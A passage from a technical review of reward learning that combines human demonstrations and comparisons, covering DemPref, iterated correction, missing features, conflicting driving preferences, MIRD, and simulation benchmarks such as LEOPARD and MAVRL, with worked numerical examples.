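Using three demonstrations instead of one helped in the landing task. In the driving task, it helped only during the first 10 comparisons, and in Fetch Reach it slowed learning. Even then, the learner did better with three demonstrations and comparisons than with comparisons alone.

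Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce in Fetch Reach, and that several poor ones concentrate the learner's belief further from the true reward. A planning program, not a person, generated the demonstrations by searching for the trajectory with the highest true reward, so a poor demonstration here is one where the search fell short. The researchers didn't test this explanation by varying demonstration quality in Fetch Reach.

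The missing Z could produce the same pattern even with perfect demonstrations, if the raw feature totals pointed away from the true weights. Repeated planner errors could also cause it, since the update treats three similar plans as three independent pieces of evidence. Rerunning the experiment with Z restored, and then with demonstrations of known quality, would separate these causes.

After this result, Palan and colleagues used a single demonstration in the rest of their experiments. Bıyık and colleagues reported the same runs in 2022, acknowledged that too many demonstrations might harm DemPref, and left open how many are best.

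### How many comparisons undo a demonstration

Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are only two candidate rewards, one true and one wrong, and that they start out equally probable. The odds of the wrong reward are its probability divided by that of the true one. If each poor demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the wrong reward, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

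Now suppose the person answers each comparison correctly with probability 0.75, while the wrong reward would predict that answer with probability 0.40. A correct answer takes ln(0.75 / 0.40) = 0.63 off the wrong reward's log-odds, and a mistaken answer adds ln(0.60 / 0.25) = 0.88. The average reduction per comparison is

0.75 × 0.63 − 0.25 × 0.88 ≈ 0.25

After one poor demonstration, it therefore takes about 4 comparisons to make the two rewards equally likely again, and after three it takes about 12. To assign 95% probability to the true reward, the program needs about 12 comparisons with no demonstrations, 16 after one poor demonstration and 24 after three.

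These are averages, and luck matters a lot with so few answers. After three poor demonstrations and 12 comparisons, the wrong reward is still ahead about 35% of the time.

In this example, the person would do better to give no demonstrations. Demonstrations worked better in Fetch Reach, presumably because the learner's real belief covers many rewards and even a mediocre demonstration rules out most of the bad ones. The example also shows that the result depends heavily on β_D. Cutting it to a third would make three demonstrations weigh as much as one did before, and the designer has to choose β_D before knowing how good the demonstrations are.

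### Iterated correction

In plain DemPref, the person never gets to say that a new trajectory is better than their own demonstration. The Atari judges had the same problem. Palan and colleagues' repair, iterated correction, keeps the demonstration in play:

1. The program shows the person their demonstration along with two new trajectories.
2. The person ranks all three.
3. The program updates its belief, and the top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question.

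To learn from a ranking, the program treats it as a series of choices in which the person picks the best trajectory, then the better of the remaining two. If the three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β_R is 1, the person makes the first choice correctly with probability 0.67 and then the second with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct with probability 0.49.

Palan and colleagues tested iterated correction in the driving and landing tasks. They generated 100 demonstrations, kept the best and the worst, and started separate runs from each. The table shows how many questions plain DemPref needed to match the results of 10 questions with iterated correction.

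| Starting demonstration | Driving | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 | far more than 25 | about 20 |
| Best of 100 | about 20 | about 15 |

The repair helped more when the demonstration was poor. In landing with the best demonstration, the improvement was not statistically significant.

Part of the gain may come from asking for more information in each query. A ranking of three trajectories can provide up to 2.6 bits, while a choice between two provides at most 1. In a separate test, the program learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the favorite among five. Iterated correction also keeps the original demonstration's influence on the belief and only adds evidence against it. Palan and colleagues did not try the repair on Fetch Reach, the one task where extra demonstrations had hurt performance.

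### Fifteen people and a real arm

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a physical Fetch robot in two ways. One system learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the gripper from a keyboard. The other, DemPref without iterated correction, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. They trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran it on the real arm, with the objects in new positions.

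Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred to use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the goal. Their rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one test layout the box stood closer than in training, so the penalty for reaching past it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

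Palan and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training layout. If the demonstration-only system used the same update as DemPref, the missing Z may have contributed. Distance from the box is never negative, so unless the program re-centered that feature, all five demonstrations would have increased its weight, even if the person had steered close to the box.

The study shows that comparisons can make up for weak demonstrations. It had no group that used comparisons alone, so it can't show whether the one demonstration helped. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

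### What the ordering theorem assumes

Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before comparisons. Their argument is that a demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the program can choose better questions after seeing it. Starting with demonstrations should therefore yield at least as much information in total.

The theorem assumes that people demonstrate according to the standard formula, with a known β_D, and that their demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same weights. The last assumption fails for drivers who want their car to drive more cautiously than they do. The theorem also assumes that answering questions doesn't change how a person demonstrates, but someone who has just judged 15 robot trajectories may well have a clearer idea of what to show.

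The proof by Bıyık and colleagues has a gap where it goes from one question to many. It depends on the chosen series of questions being at least as informative as the one it replaces. But the program picks each question as if it were the last, which may not produce the best series, and they acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this kind of selection.

More importantly for Fetch Reach, the theorem treats any narrowing of the learner's belief as information, even if the belief narrows around the wrong weights. It therefore doesn't rule out harm from misleading demonstrations, and it doesn't establish how many to collect.

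Bıyık and colleagues compared giving a demonstration before and after the comparisons. They used an almost ideal demonstration, the highest-reward trajectory in the pool used to pre-generate 500,000 questions, and raised β_D to 0.2 to reflect its quality. Over 100 runs in each of four simulated tasks, giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better, and the gap was especially small on the Fetch arm.

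Fitzgerald and colleagues compared a fixed order of feedback types with a flexible one. Their program estimates how much it would learn from a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no rating, and selects the best. In most tasks it selected one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. On average it learned better than DemPref, which always took three demonstrations first. The advantage was clearest when every question began from the same position, so a second demonstration would look much like the first.

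The simulated teacher in that test made no deliberate errors, so DemPref's extra demonstrations were probably more redundant than misleading. The two programs also chose their comparisons by different rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the order.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

DemPref can only express rewards built from the features it has. Mehta and Losey (2024) removed one of those features in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They simulated 500 people who placed different weights on a robot arm's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered 10 comparisons.

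DemPref beat Mehta and Losey's own method when it had all three features, but it got worse with more comparisons when one feature was missing. The comparisons were supposed to refine its belief about the reward, and they damaged it even though people answered according to their true preferences. For example, a person may prefer a trajectory because it stays away from the ball. If that trajectory also runs higher, a program with no feature for the ball will attribute the preference to height.

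The same thing happened with physical corrections, in which a person pushes a moving arm onto a better path. Mehta and Losey tested Coactive, a method that learns feature weights from such pushes, giving it one demonstration and 19 corrections from each of 10 simulated people. In one task, the person wanted the arm to avoid passing over a laptop, but the robot's only feature was distance to the goal, so Coactive treated every push as evidence about how much that distance mattered. Its trajectories were significantly worse than those from Mehta and Losey's method in this task and in another where the arm had to keep a cup upright. In a third task, where the arm had to stay close to the table, the difference was not significant.

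Mehta and Losey avoid the problem by training neural networks to score robot states directly, without a fixed list of features. But their method performs worse when the list would have been right. For example, Coactive beat it on the cup task when every feature was known.

Their method has a weakness similar to that of the automatic labels in Atari. It distorts each demonstration at random and trains the networks to score the original above the distorted copies. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short. If a distorted copy happened to reach further, the networks would still be trained to score it below the original, even though it was better. The same person could still recognize a full reach in a comparison. Mehta and Losey suggest using such disagreements between demonstrations and comparisons to find out which kind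 of feedback is biased, but they did not test this.

They also tested an adaptation of the 2018 Atari method on a real robot arm, with 15 people who each gave two demonstrations and answered four comparisons. The adaptation did significantly worse than their own method on all three tasks. However, four comparisons are very few for a method that needed about 1,000 in Atari, and their method also received physical corrections.

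### Discarding part of a demonstration

A demonstration can be right about one feature and misleading about another. Someone using a robot arm to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to a person. DemPref's update has a single β_D, so it treats the demonstration as equally reliable about both features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that DemPref must then use its first comparisons to correct what it learned about the neglected feature.

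Their method sorts the features before it asks anything. It uses the variation across demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected, and a language model to flag features that have nothing to do with the task. It then rebuilds the belief in three parts:

- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps what the demonstrations taught.
- For neglected features, it discards the demonstrations' evidence and starts from no opinion.
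- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights near zero.

In simulation, with 10 demonstrations and one or two neglected features, the rebuilt belief beat the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. Both were scored by the true reward of the trajectories that their learned weights ranked highest. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in a kitchen scene where the simulated person neglected two features.

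Another version corrected only the irrelevant features and kept all the other evidence from the demonstrations. It did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. Discarding some of the demonstrations' evidence about relevant features therefore improved the result, which is more direct evidence than the Fetch Reach runs that a misleading starting belief does harm. But when the program wrongly marked a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

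Merker and colleagues also tried telling the person which neglected features to focus on when comparing trajectories. With one neglected feature, this helped for the first few comparisons and then made the reward worse. The person's answers kept raising the weight on that feature but gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the other weights had to shrink. For example, suppose the right weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for distance from the person. If the weight for distance from the person rises to 0.9, the weight for distance from the laptop can be at most 0.44.

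In a study with 12 people, the rebuilt belief and the instructions each improved the learned reward significantly after 10 comparisons, and using both worked best. The researchers supplied the correct sorting of features, so the study did not test what happens when the program sorts them incorrectly. One participant who received the instructions was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

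## Fused rewards that match neither source

Better demonstrations or a fuller list of features would have prevented many of the robot-arm failures. Neither helps if a person wants a machine to act differently from how they act. The best evidence that people want this comes from research on self-driving cars.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes and stopping at lights. In the second, they rode as passengers while the simulator performed six of those tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. None of them knew that one style was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the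 tasks, and smoothed out swerves caused by the simulator's sensitive steering.

The students rated how much they would like each driving style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own. Basu and colleagues also scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). The researchers combined the six tasks into four groups, and the difference was significant in only two. In another group, several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than their own. The overall test also treated each student's ratings on different tasks as separate data points, so the evidence is probably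 weaker than the p-value suggests.

Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. People who say they want a car to drive like them could therefore be giving a sincere but misleading answer.

This experiment measured a disagreement between how the students drove and which driving style they preferred. Basu and colleagues did not train a learner on the two signals, so the experiment doesn't show what a combined reward would have done. The students could also choose only among four styles, in a simulator that did not move.

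Later studies support the average result but find large differences between people. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On highways, they said they would drive at 118 km/h on average and would want the automated car to go 114 km/h. The gap depended on trust. The fitted model predicts that people with the least trust in automated cars want the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would drive, while people with the most trust want almost exactly their own speed. These were stated intentions, and nobody rode in a car.

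In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some participants preferred a driving style like their own, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. In *MAVERIC* (2023), Schrum, Sumner and colleagues ran two simulator studies with 54 people in total and found that personality, fast driving and perceived similarity all affected how strongly people preferred a style like their own.

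Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still assume in *STAGE* that people want a car to drive in their own style, but their system also lets users set how aggressively the car drives, so they can correct a wrong guess.

### What happens when a program adds the rewards

Suppose a person's demonstrations favor a 10-meter gap to the car ahead, and the same person's comparisons as a passenger favor 30 meters. If each reward falls with the square of the distance from its preferred gap, their sum is

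R(gap) = −(gap − 10)² − (gap − 30)² = −2 × (gap − 20)² − 200

The car keeps a gap of 20 meters, which neither source favored.

Multiplying probabilities gives the same answer with unwarranted confidence. Suppose the program represents each signal as a normal distribution over the person's preferred gap, one centered on 10 meters and the other on 30, each with a standard deviation of 1 meter. Their product is centered on 20 meters and has a standard deviation of 0.7 meters. The program is then more certain than it would be from either signal alone, even though 20 meters is ten standard deviations from the center of each signal's distribution.

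The result is worse if the middle option is dangerous. Let x be the car's position in meters to the right of an obstacle's center, and suppose the car hits the obstacle if x is between −1 and 1. The demonstrations favor passing at −1.5 and the comparisons favor passing at 1.5. The sum is

R(x) = −(x + 1.5)² − (x − 1.5)² = −2x² − 4.5

The combined reward is highest at x = 0, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. Giving one source more weight moves the best position toward the side that source favors, but the car doesn't clear the obstacle until one weight is more than five times the other. A large collision penalty would prevent the crash, but the car would then pass 1 meter from the obstacle, the closest the penalty allows and half a meter closer than either source favored.

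### When a compromise is acceptable

A compromise between two rewards is reasonable if each reward scores it above the other reward's optimum. In the first example, a 20-meter gap scores −100 under both rewards, while a 30-meter gap scores −400 under the reward from demonstrations and a 10-meter gap scores −400 under the reward from comparisons. The 20-meter midpoint is therefore a reasonable compromise.

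At the obstacle, the formulas also make the midpoint a good second choice. Each gives the crash there −2.25 and passing on the opposite side −9, but any real driver would rather pass on the "wrong" side than crash. The formulas are wrong because no demonstration or comparison included a crash, so its value came only from the squared distance.

The compromise between the two sources also has to complete the task. In the earlier example of averaged rewards, the arm stopped in front of the box and failed the task, even though both sources ranked stopping second.

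Finally, both signals have to be relevant to the decision. If comparisons made as a passenger reveal what the person wants from an automated car, 30 meters is the right gap and 20 meters is an error, even though the demonstrations sincerely reflect how that person likes to drive.

Averaging worked well in a speed-control system that Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The system plans a car's speed from map data, and the driver can override it with the pedals. After each drive, the system shifts the driver's corrections slightly earlier to allow for reaction time, then averages the corrected speeds with the planned ones. Among 43 drivers in a simulator, satisfaction was significantly higher and interventions were less frequent than with the same system without learning.

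Two features of this design make averaging safer. The drivers made their corrections while the automation was running, so the corrections showed what they wanted from the car. They could also correct the averaged plan again. If the plan is 50 km/h and the driver wants 60, the next plan is 55, and another correction to 60 raises it to 57.5. Schwager and colleagues did not test whether copying the driver's speeds would have worked better than averaging.

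### Keeping several possible rewards

When two sources conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose keeping a range of possible rewards until the agent learns more. They give the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest:

| Flight | Penalty if time matters most | Penalty if cost matters most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
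| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 100 |

If the assistant adds the two penalties, it picks the five-hour flight, which is not the best option under either reward. That flight may be a fair compromise, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should treat all four flights as possible choices and ask Alice before booking.

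Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behavior that two rewards produce instead of averaging the rewards:

1. Draw a random fraction, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, with about that fraction from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.
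4. Repeat with new fractions to build up a collection of possible rewards.

Every reward in the collection leads to average feature values between those of the two original agents. If both agents avoid collisions, and collisions are a feature, an agent following any of these rewards also avoids them. MIRD would therefore protect the car at the obstacle, where adding the rewards did not. This protection is lost if the feature list omits collisions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also proved that following any reward in the collection is, on average, no worse than following the worse of the two originals. Both results assume an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always.

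MIRD and simpler methods were tested in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. A penalty discourages the agent from actions that would leave it unable to pursue a reward it still considers possible.

In one test, the first reward valued only toast, at 1, and the second valued only cake, at between 0.01 and 0.7. The best response was to make dough, which keeps both options open, and then stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD followed the larger reward less often than any method that worked directly on the reward values. But it sometimes did nothing, because step 3 can assign a negative value to dough when the simulated agents happened to make only toast.

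Another simple method puts a normal distribution around the average of the two rewards. It failed even when both rewards favored cake. The distribution gave cake a mean of about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent refused to bake.

A third test shows that the right amount of caution depends on how much the designer trusts the inputs. One reward strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. MIRD made dough, because neither reward on its own would lead to pasta. Making dough is correct if one of the two rewards is right. If each reward could be wrong about its favorite dish, pasta might be the best choice, and the agent should save the flour. A variant called MIRD-IF, which also considers rewards that mix individual values from the two inputs, saved the flour but therefore made no food.

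MIRD needs a known model of the environment and a lot of computation, since every reward in the collection requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers set most of the kitchen rewards by hand and inferred one from a cake already in the room, rather than learning any from demonstrations and comparisons.

Staying uncertain helps only if the agent can learn more later. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that names the features its demonstrations left unclear and asks for new demonstrations that address them. In a study with a physical robot, this produced rewards closer to people's intentions than other ways of asking did. The robot learned only from demonstrations, so the study did not test whether such questions can resolve a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons.

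### Apparent conflicts from a wrong rationality coefficient

Demonstrations and comparisons based on the same reward can also seem to conflict if the program misjudges how reliably each signal follows that reward. Ghosal and colleagues studied this case by telling seven participants which reward to pursue. The participants moved a marker across a grid of colored squares, where each color had a known value. Demonstrating was hard because the marker took six steps a second and kept sliding unless the participant steered. Comparing two finished routes was easy because participants had no time limit and could see how many steps each route took on each color.

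Ghosal and colleagues compared fixing β at 1 with fitting it separately to each person's demonstrations and comparisons. Fitting β significantly improved the reward learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not the one learned from comparisons (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the program chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

A wrong β affects both which feedback the program requests and how it interprets the answers. In one simulation, the program assumed β was 1 for both demonstrations and comparisons, but the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. The program undervalued comparisons, so correcting β when choosing questions made a large difference. In another simulation, the program assumed 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons. Correcting β when interpreting the answers mattered more in that case,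 because the program had been treating mistakes as deliberate choices.

The driving example gives a rough idea of the effect. If β serves as the weight on each reward, equal values give a gap of 20 meters. Values of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons give

(0.1 × 10 + 10 × 30) / (0.1 + 10) = 29.8 meters

If the demonstrations were that clumsy, 29.8 meters is close to what the person wanted, and the apparent conflict came from trusting the demonstrations too much.

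Fitting β can also help when errors are consistent. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was both short-sighted and too focused on intense moments. The loss from using the learned reward was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, on a scale where 0 matches the true reward and 1 matches random behavior. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

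Fitting β can make the result worse when demonstrations and comparisons genuinely disagree. A skilled driver might follow an assigned reward almost perfectly in both, which would give each a high β and make the program more confident in two incompatible answers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model of human choice and shows that, as β grows without limit, each piece of feedback becomes a strict constraint on the reward. If a demonstration requires a 10-meter gap to score at least as high as a 30-meter gap, and a comparison requires the reverse, only rewards that score the two equally remain. The program would then conclude that the person has no preference between the gaps, although both signals expressed a clear one.

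### Very little direct evidence from trained agents

There is almost no direct evidence that conflicts between demonstrations and comparisons have led a trained robot or game agent to do something neither source endorsed. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge may be an example, but it is unclear whether its judges disagreed with the demonstrator.

The closest experiment, in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), combined conflicting rankings from simulated experts. It used 100 pairs of experts with different rewards. Each pair answered 15 questions by ranking six trajectories, and the answers were not labeled by expert. When the program fitted a single reward to each pair's answers, its average error grew as more answers came in. Most of the growth came from pairs whose rewards were far apart, where the single reward matched neither expert. When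 the program fitted two rewards, the error fell.

In this comparison, Myers and colleagues measured errors in the reward weights but did not report how an agent trained on the single reward would behave. Their solution needs richer feedback than most systems collect. Choices between two trajectories are not always enough to separate two rewards, but rankings of six trajectories are enough in principle, given unlimited answers. Sorting the data by person would not remove the need for richer feedback because, as they note, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

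A direct test would be to record people driving, have the same people compare rides as passengers, and train three policies: one on the demonstrations, one on the comparisons, and one on both. The participants would then rate all three without knowing which was which. The route would need some situations where the midpoint between the two signals is harmless, such as following another car, and some where it is dangerous, such as passing an obstacle.

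## Simulation tests where combining feedback did not help

In several simulation tests from 2024 to 2026, learners given both demonstrations and comparisons did no better than learners given only one. In a simulator, researchers can generate both signals from one known reward, which rules out the kind of disagreement between them that drivers show. When they do, a lack of improvement must come from the learning method, the amount of feedback or mistakes in the feedback.

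### Splitting a fixed budget between the two signals

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD, which trains its reward model on all the feedback at once, on four simulated tasks. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a jointed body learns to run. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land, and in Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. For each task, they found how many comparisons LEOPARD needed to do moderately well without demonstrations, and how many demonstrations it needed without comparisons. Learners that used both got half of each amount. Some learners also got bad demonstrations from agents trained to do as badly as possible.

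The table gives the average true reward over 16 runs, with its standard error.

| Task | Comparisons | Good demonstrations | Comparisons and good demonstrations | Good and bad demonstrations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 | 2,870 ± 609 | 3,640 ± 603 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 | 883 ± 79 | 514 ± 133 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 | −169 ± 107 | −120 ± 11 |
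| Ant | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 | 754 ± 339 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Replacing half of the good demonstrations with comparisons raised the average on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking and lowered it on Lunar Lander and Ant. None of these differences is large compared with the variation between runs. The drop on Lunar Lander is about 1.9 times its standard error, and the other three differences are smaller than their standard errors. The mix beat comparisons alone on all four tasks.

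In Brown and colleagues' table of scores, good and bad demonstrations without comparisons have the best average on Cliff Walking, although they write that the full mixture scored highest. The Cliff Walking averages leave out runs that fell below −3,000 in any round after the first, which removed three of the 16 runs with good demonstrations alone and two of the 16 with good demonstrations and comparisons.

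Agents trained on comparisons alone failed on Cliff Walking, averaging −252 points with almost no spread. An agent loses 1 point for each of the 250 steps and 100 for a fall, and gains 5 for each step spent at the goal, so one that stays away from the edge but never reaches the goal scores −250. Like the passive agents in Montezuma's Revenge, these agents had apparently learned to avoid danger but not to complete the task, even though the synthetic annotator gave credit for getting closer to the goal.

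### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Brown and colleagues also tested the common sequence of training a reward model on demonstrations and then on comparisons. They used DeepIRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network, for the first stage.

The other baseline was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), a 2022 method that trains one reward model to distinguish demonstrations from agent behavior and to fit comparisons. Like LEOPARD, it uses both kinds of feedback throughout training.

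The next table shows each baseline's best average among several reward-model training lengths. Learners that used both demonstrations and comparisons again had half as many of each.

| Task | DeepIRL, demonstrations alone | DeepIRL, then comparisons | AILP, demonstrations alone | AILP, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,790 | 1,540 | −45 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 849 | 1 | 554 | −172 |
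| Lunar Lander | −159 | −1,720 | −100 | −684 |
| Ant | 1,780 | −766 | 555 | 150 |

LEOPARD with both signals beat both baselines by a wide margin on every task. The sequence also did worse than DeepIRL with demonstrations alone on every task, though only slightly on Half Cheetah. Halving the demonstrations probably explains part of the gap. But LEOPARD's scores fell far less under the same halving, so the way the sequence combined the signals is a likely cause of the rest. The sequence was also unstable. Its score of 1 on Cliff Walking excludes seven of 16 runs that fell below −3,000, while DeepIRL with demonstrations alone had no such runs.

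Brown and colleagues worry that, in this sequence, the second stage can erase what the model learned only from the demonstrations. Suppose that, after the first stage, the reward model gives 10 for picking up a key, and that no clip in the second stage contains a key. The comparisons then provide no evidence about that reward, so nothing keeps it at 10. If regularization, which keeps a network's weights small, shrinks each weight by 1% at every update, the reward for the key would fall to about 0.5 after 300 updates. A neural network also uses the same weights to score many different situations, so an update that fits two clips of walking can change the reward for the key.

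The second stage, which trains on comparisons, may also never use what the reward model learned from the demonstrations. If the policy explores too little in the first stage, it may not reach the key before the comparisons start, in which case the annotator never sees a clip where the key matters. With a joint loss, a drop in the key's reward would raise the loss, so training would push the reward back up.

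The experiment did not measure forgetting, which the researchers could have done by comparing how the reward model scored the demonstrations before and after the second stage. LEOPARD also had other advantages over the sequential method, including a ranking of the demonstrations by their true reward, which neither baseline could use. LEOPARD trained its reward model until the loss stopped improving much, but DeepIRL's loss has no lower limit, so the researchers had to fix its training length in advance.

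AILP did worse on three tasks when trained on both demonstrations and comparisons than when trained on demonstrations alone, and it learned almost nothing on Half Cheetah either way. However, Brown and colleagues wrote their own version of AILP and used only its loss functions. They left out an opening phase in which the policy explores as widely as possible, and a rule for choosing informative comparisons. They note that LEOPARD could also use both additions, but their scores are weak evidence about the complete AILP method.

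*Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ogurlu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also found that training on comparisons after demonstrations hurt performance. It used cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. With two flawless demonstrations, an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning recovered a reward that trained a perfect policy. Ogurlu then used an imperfect demonstrator that averaged 474 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 64. The reward model learned from 20 or 60 demonstrations from this demonstrator and then from 100 or 300 comparisons. New policies trained on the final rewards averaged only about 160 points over four random seeds, and inverse reinforcement learning alone did better.

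The comparisons were added to the same demonstrations, so a smaller number of demonstrations cannot explain the drop. But the test covered one easy task with four seeds and included no run on comparisons alone, and Ogurlu did not look for the cause. The comparisons may have carried little information. Cart-pole normally gives the same reward for every step on which the pole stays up, so two clips of successful balancing are equally good.

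A companion thesis, *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Bǎtrîneanu, 2022), used the same sequence on cart-pole and a pendulum task to see whether demonstrations could reduce the number of comparisons. It reports promising results, but they depended heavily on the task and on the number and quality of the demonstrations. Together, the two theses provide too little evidence to reject the sequence, but they do give a reason to test it on each new task.

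### Averaging separate reward models

Another way to avoid forgetting is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and average their outputs. Metz and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states, and comparisons between such groups. They trained each model on 10,000 pieces of synthetic feedback, then kept it frozen while using it to train a policy.

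The six models produced rewards on different scales, so the program subtracted each model's running average from its output and divided by its running standard deviation before averaging the six. On Half Cheetah, policies trained on this combined reward matched those trained on the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, they did no better than the average single-feedback policy, and sometimes did worse.

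An equal average gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to models that seemed more certain. Each reward model contained several overlapping sub-models, and the spread σ of their predictions served as its uncertainty:

combined reward = sum of (prediction / σ) / sum of (1 / σ)

Suppose one model predicts 1.0 with a spread of 0.1, and another predicts −0.5 with a spread of 0.5. Averaging them equally gives 0.25, but weighting each by the inverse of its spread gives (10 − 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. This weighting helps only if a small spread means the prediction is accurate. Sub-models that learned from the same misleading data can agree on a wrong reward, and Metz and colleagues list badly calibrated uncertainty as a possible limitation.

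Their preliminary trials on Half Cheetah suggest that choosing which kinds of feedback to average matters more. In four runs per setup, every pair without corrections, including demonstrations and comparisons, did better than either of its members alone. Corrections gave the worst results on their own, and averages that included them were less successful. These trials used a simpler form of feedback on single steps and only one task, so they do not show that combining demonstrations and comparisons would have helped on Walker2d.

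Picking the best reward models is also hard, because how closely a model matched the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the policies trained on it performed. On Humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly, yet policies trained on them were almost as good as the experts that supplied the demonstrations. On Swimmer, rewards learned from demonstrations produced better policies than those learned from any other kind of feedback. On Ant, learned rewards correlated well with the true reward but produced weaker policies.

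One likely reason is that correlation counts every behavior in the test data, including many that a trained policy will never repeat. A reward that gives high scores to expert behavior but confuses two kinds of falling has a low correlation. Even so, a policy trained on it can still learn the expert's behavior. An engineer who kept only the reward models with high correlations might therefore discard the most useful one.

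### One reward model for four kinds of feedback

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) replaced the average with a single reward model. Like Jeon and colleagues, they look for a reward that makes all the feedback jointly probable. They model comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, demonstrations with a formula that favors actions with high long-term value, and ratings and emergency stops each with their own formula. The reward model also estimates the uncertainty of each reward.

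With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL outperformed an average of separate reward models. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, MAVRL scored 100 on a grid with a cliff, and the average scored 54.9. On Lunar Lander, MAVRL scored 93.5 and the average scored 59.9.

The benefit was much less clear for demonstrations and comparisons without the other two. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

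| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Cart-pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Combining demonstrations and comparisons beat the better of the two alone only on cart-pole. Most of the other gaps are small, but on Lunar Lander the score dropped from 115.7 with 32 demonstrations alone to 75.6 with the same number of demonstrations plus 256 comparisons. Adding information about the same reward therefore made the policy much worse, and Baur and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

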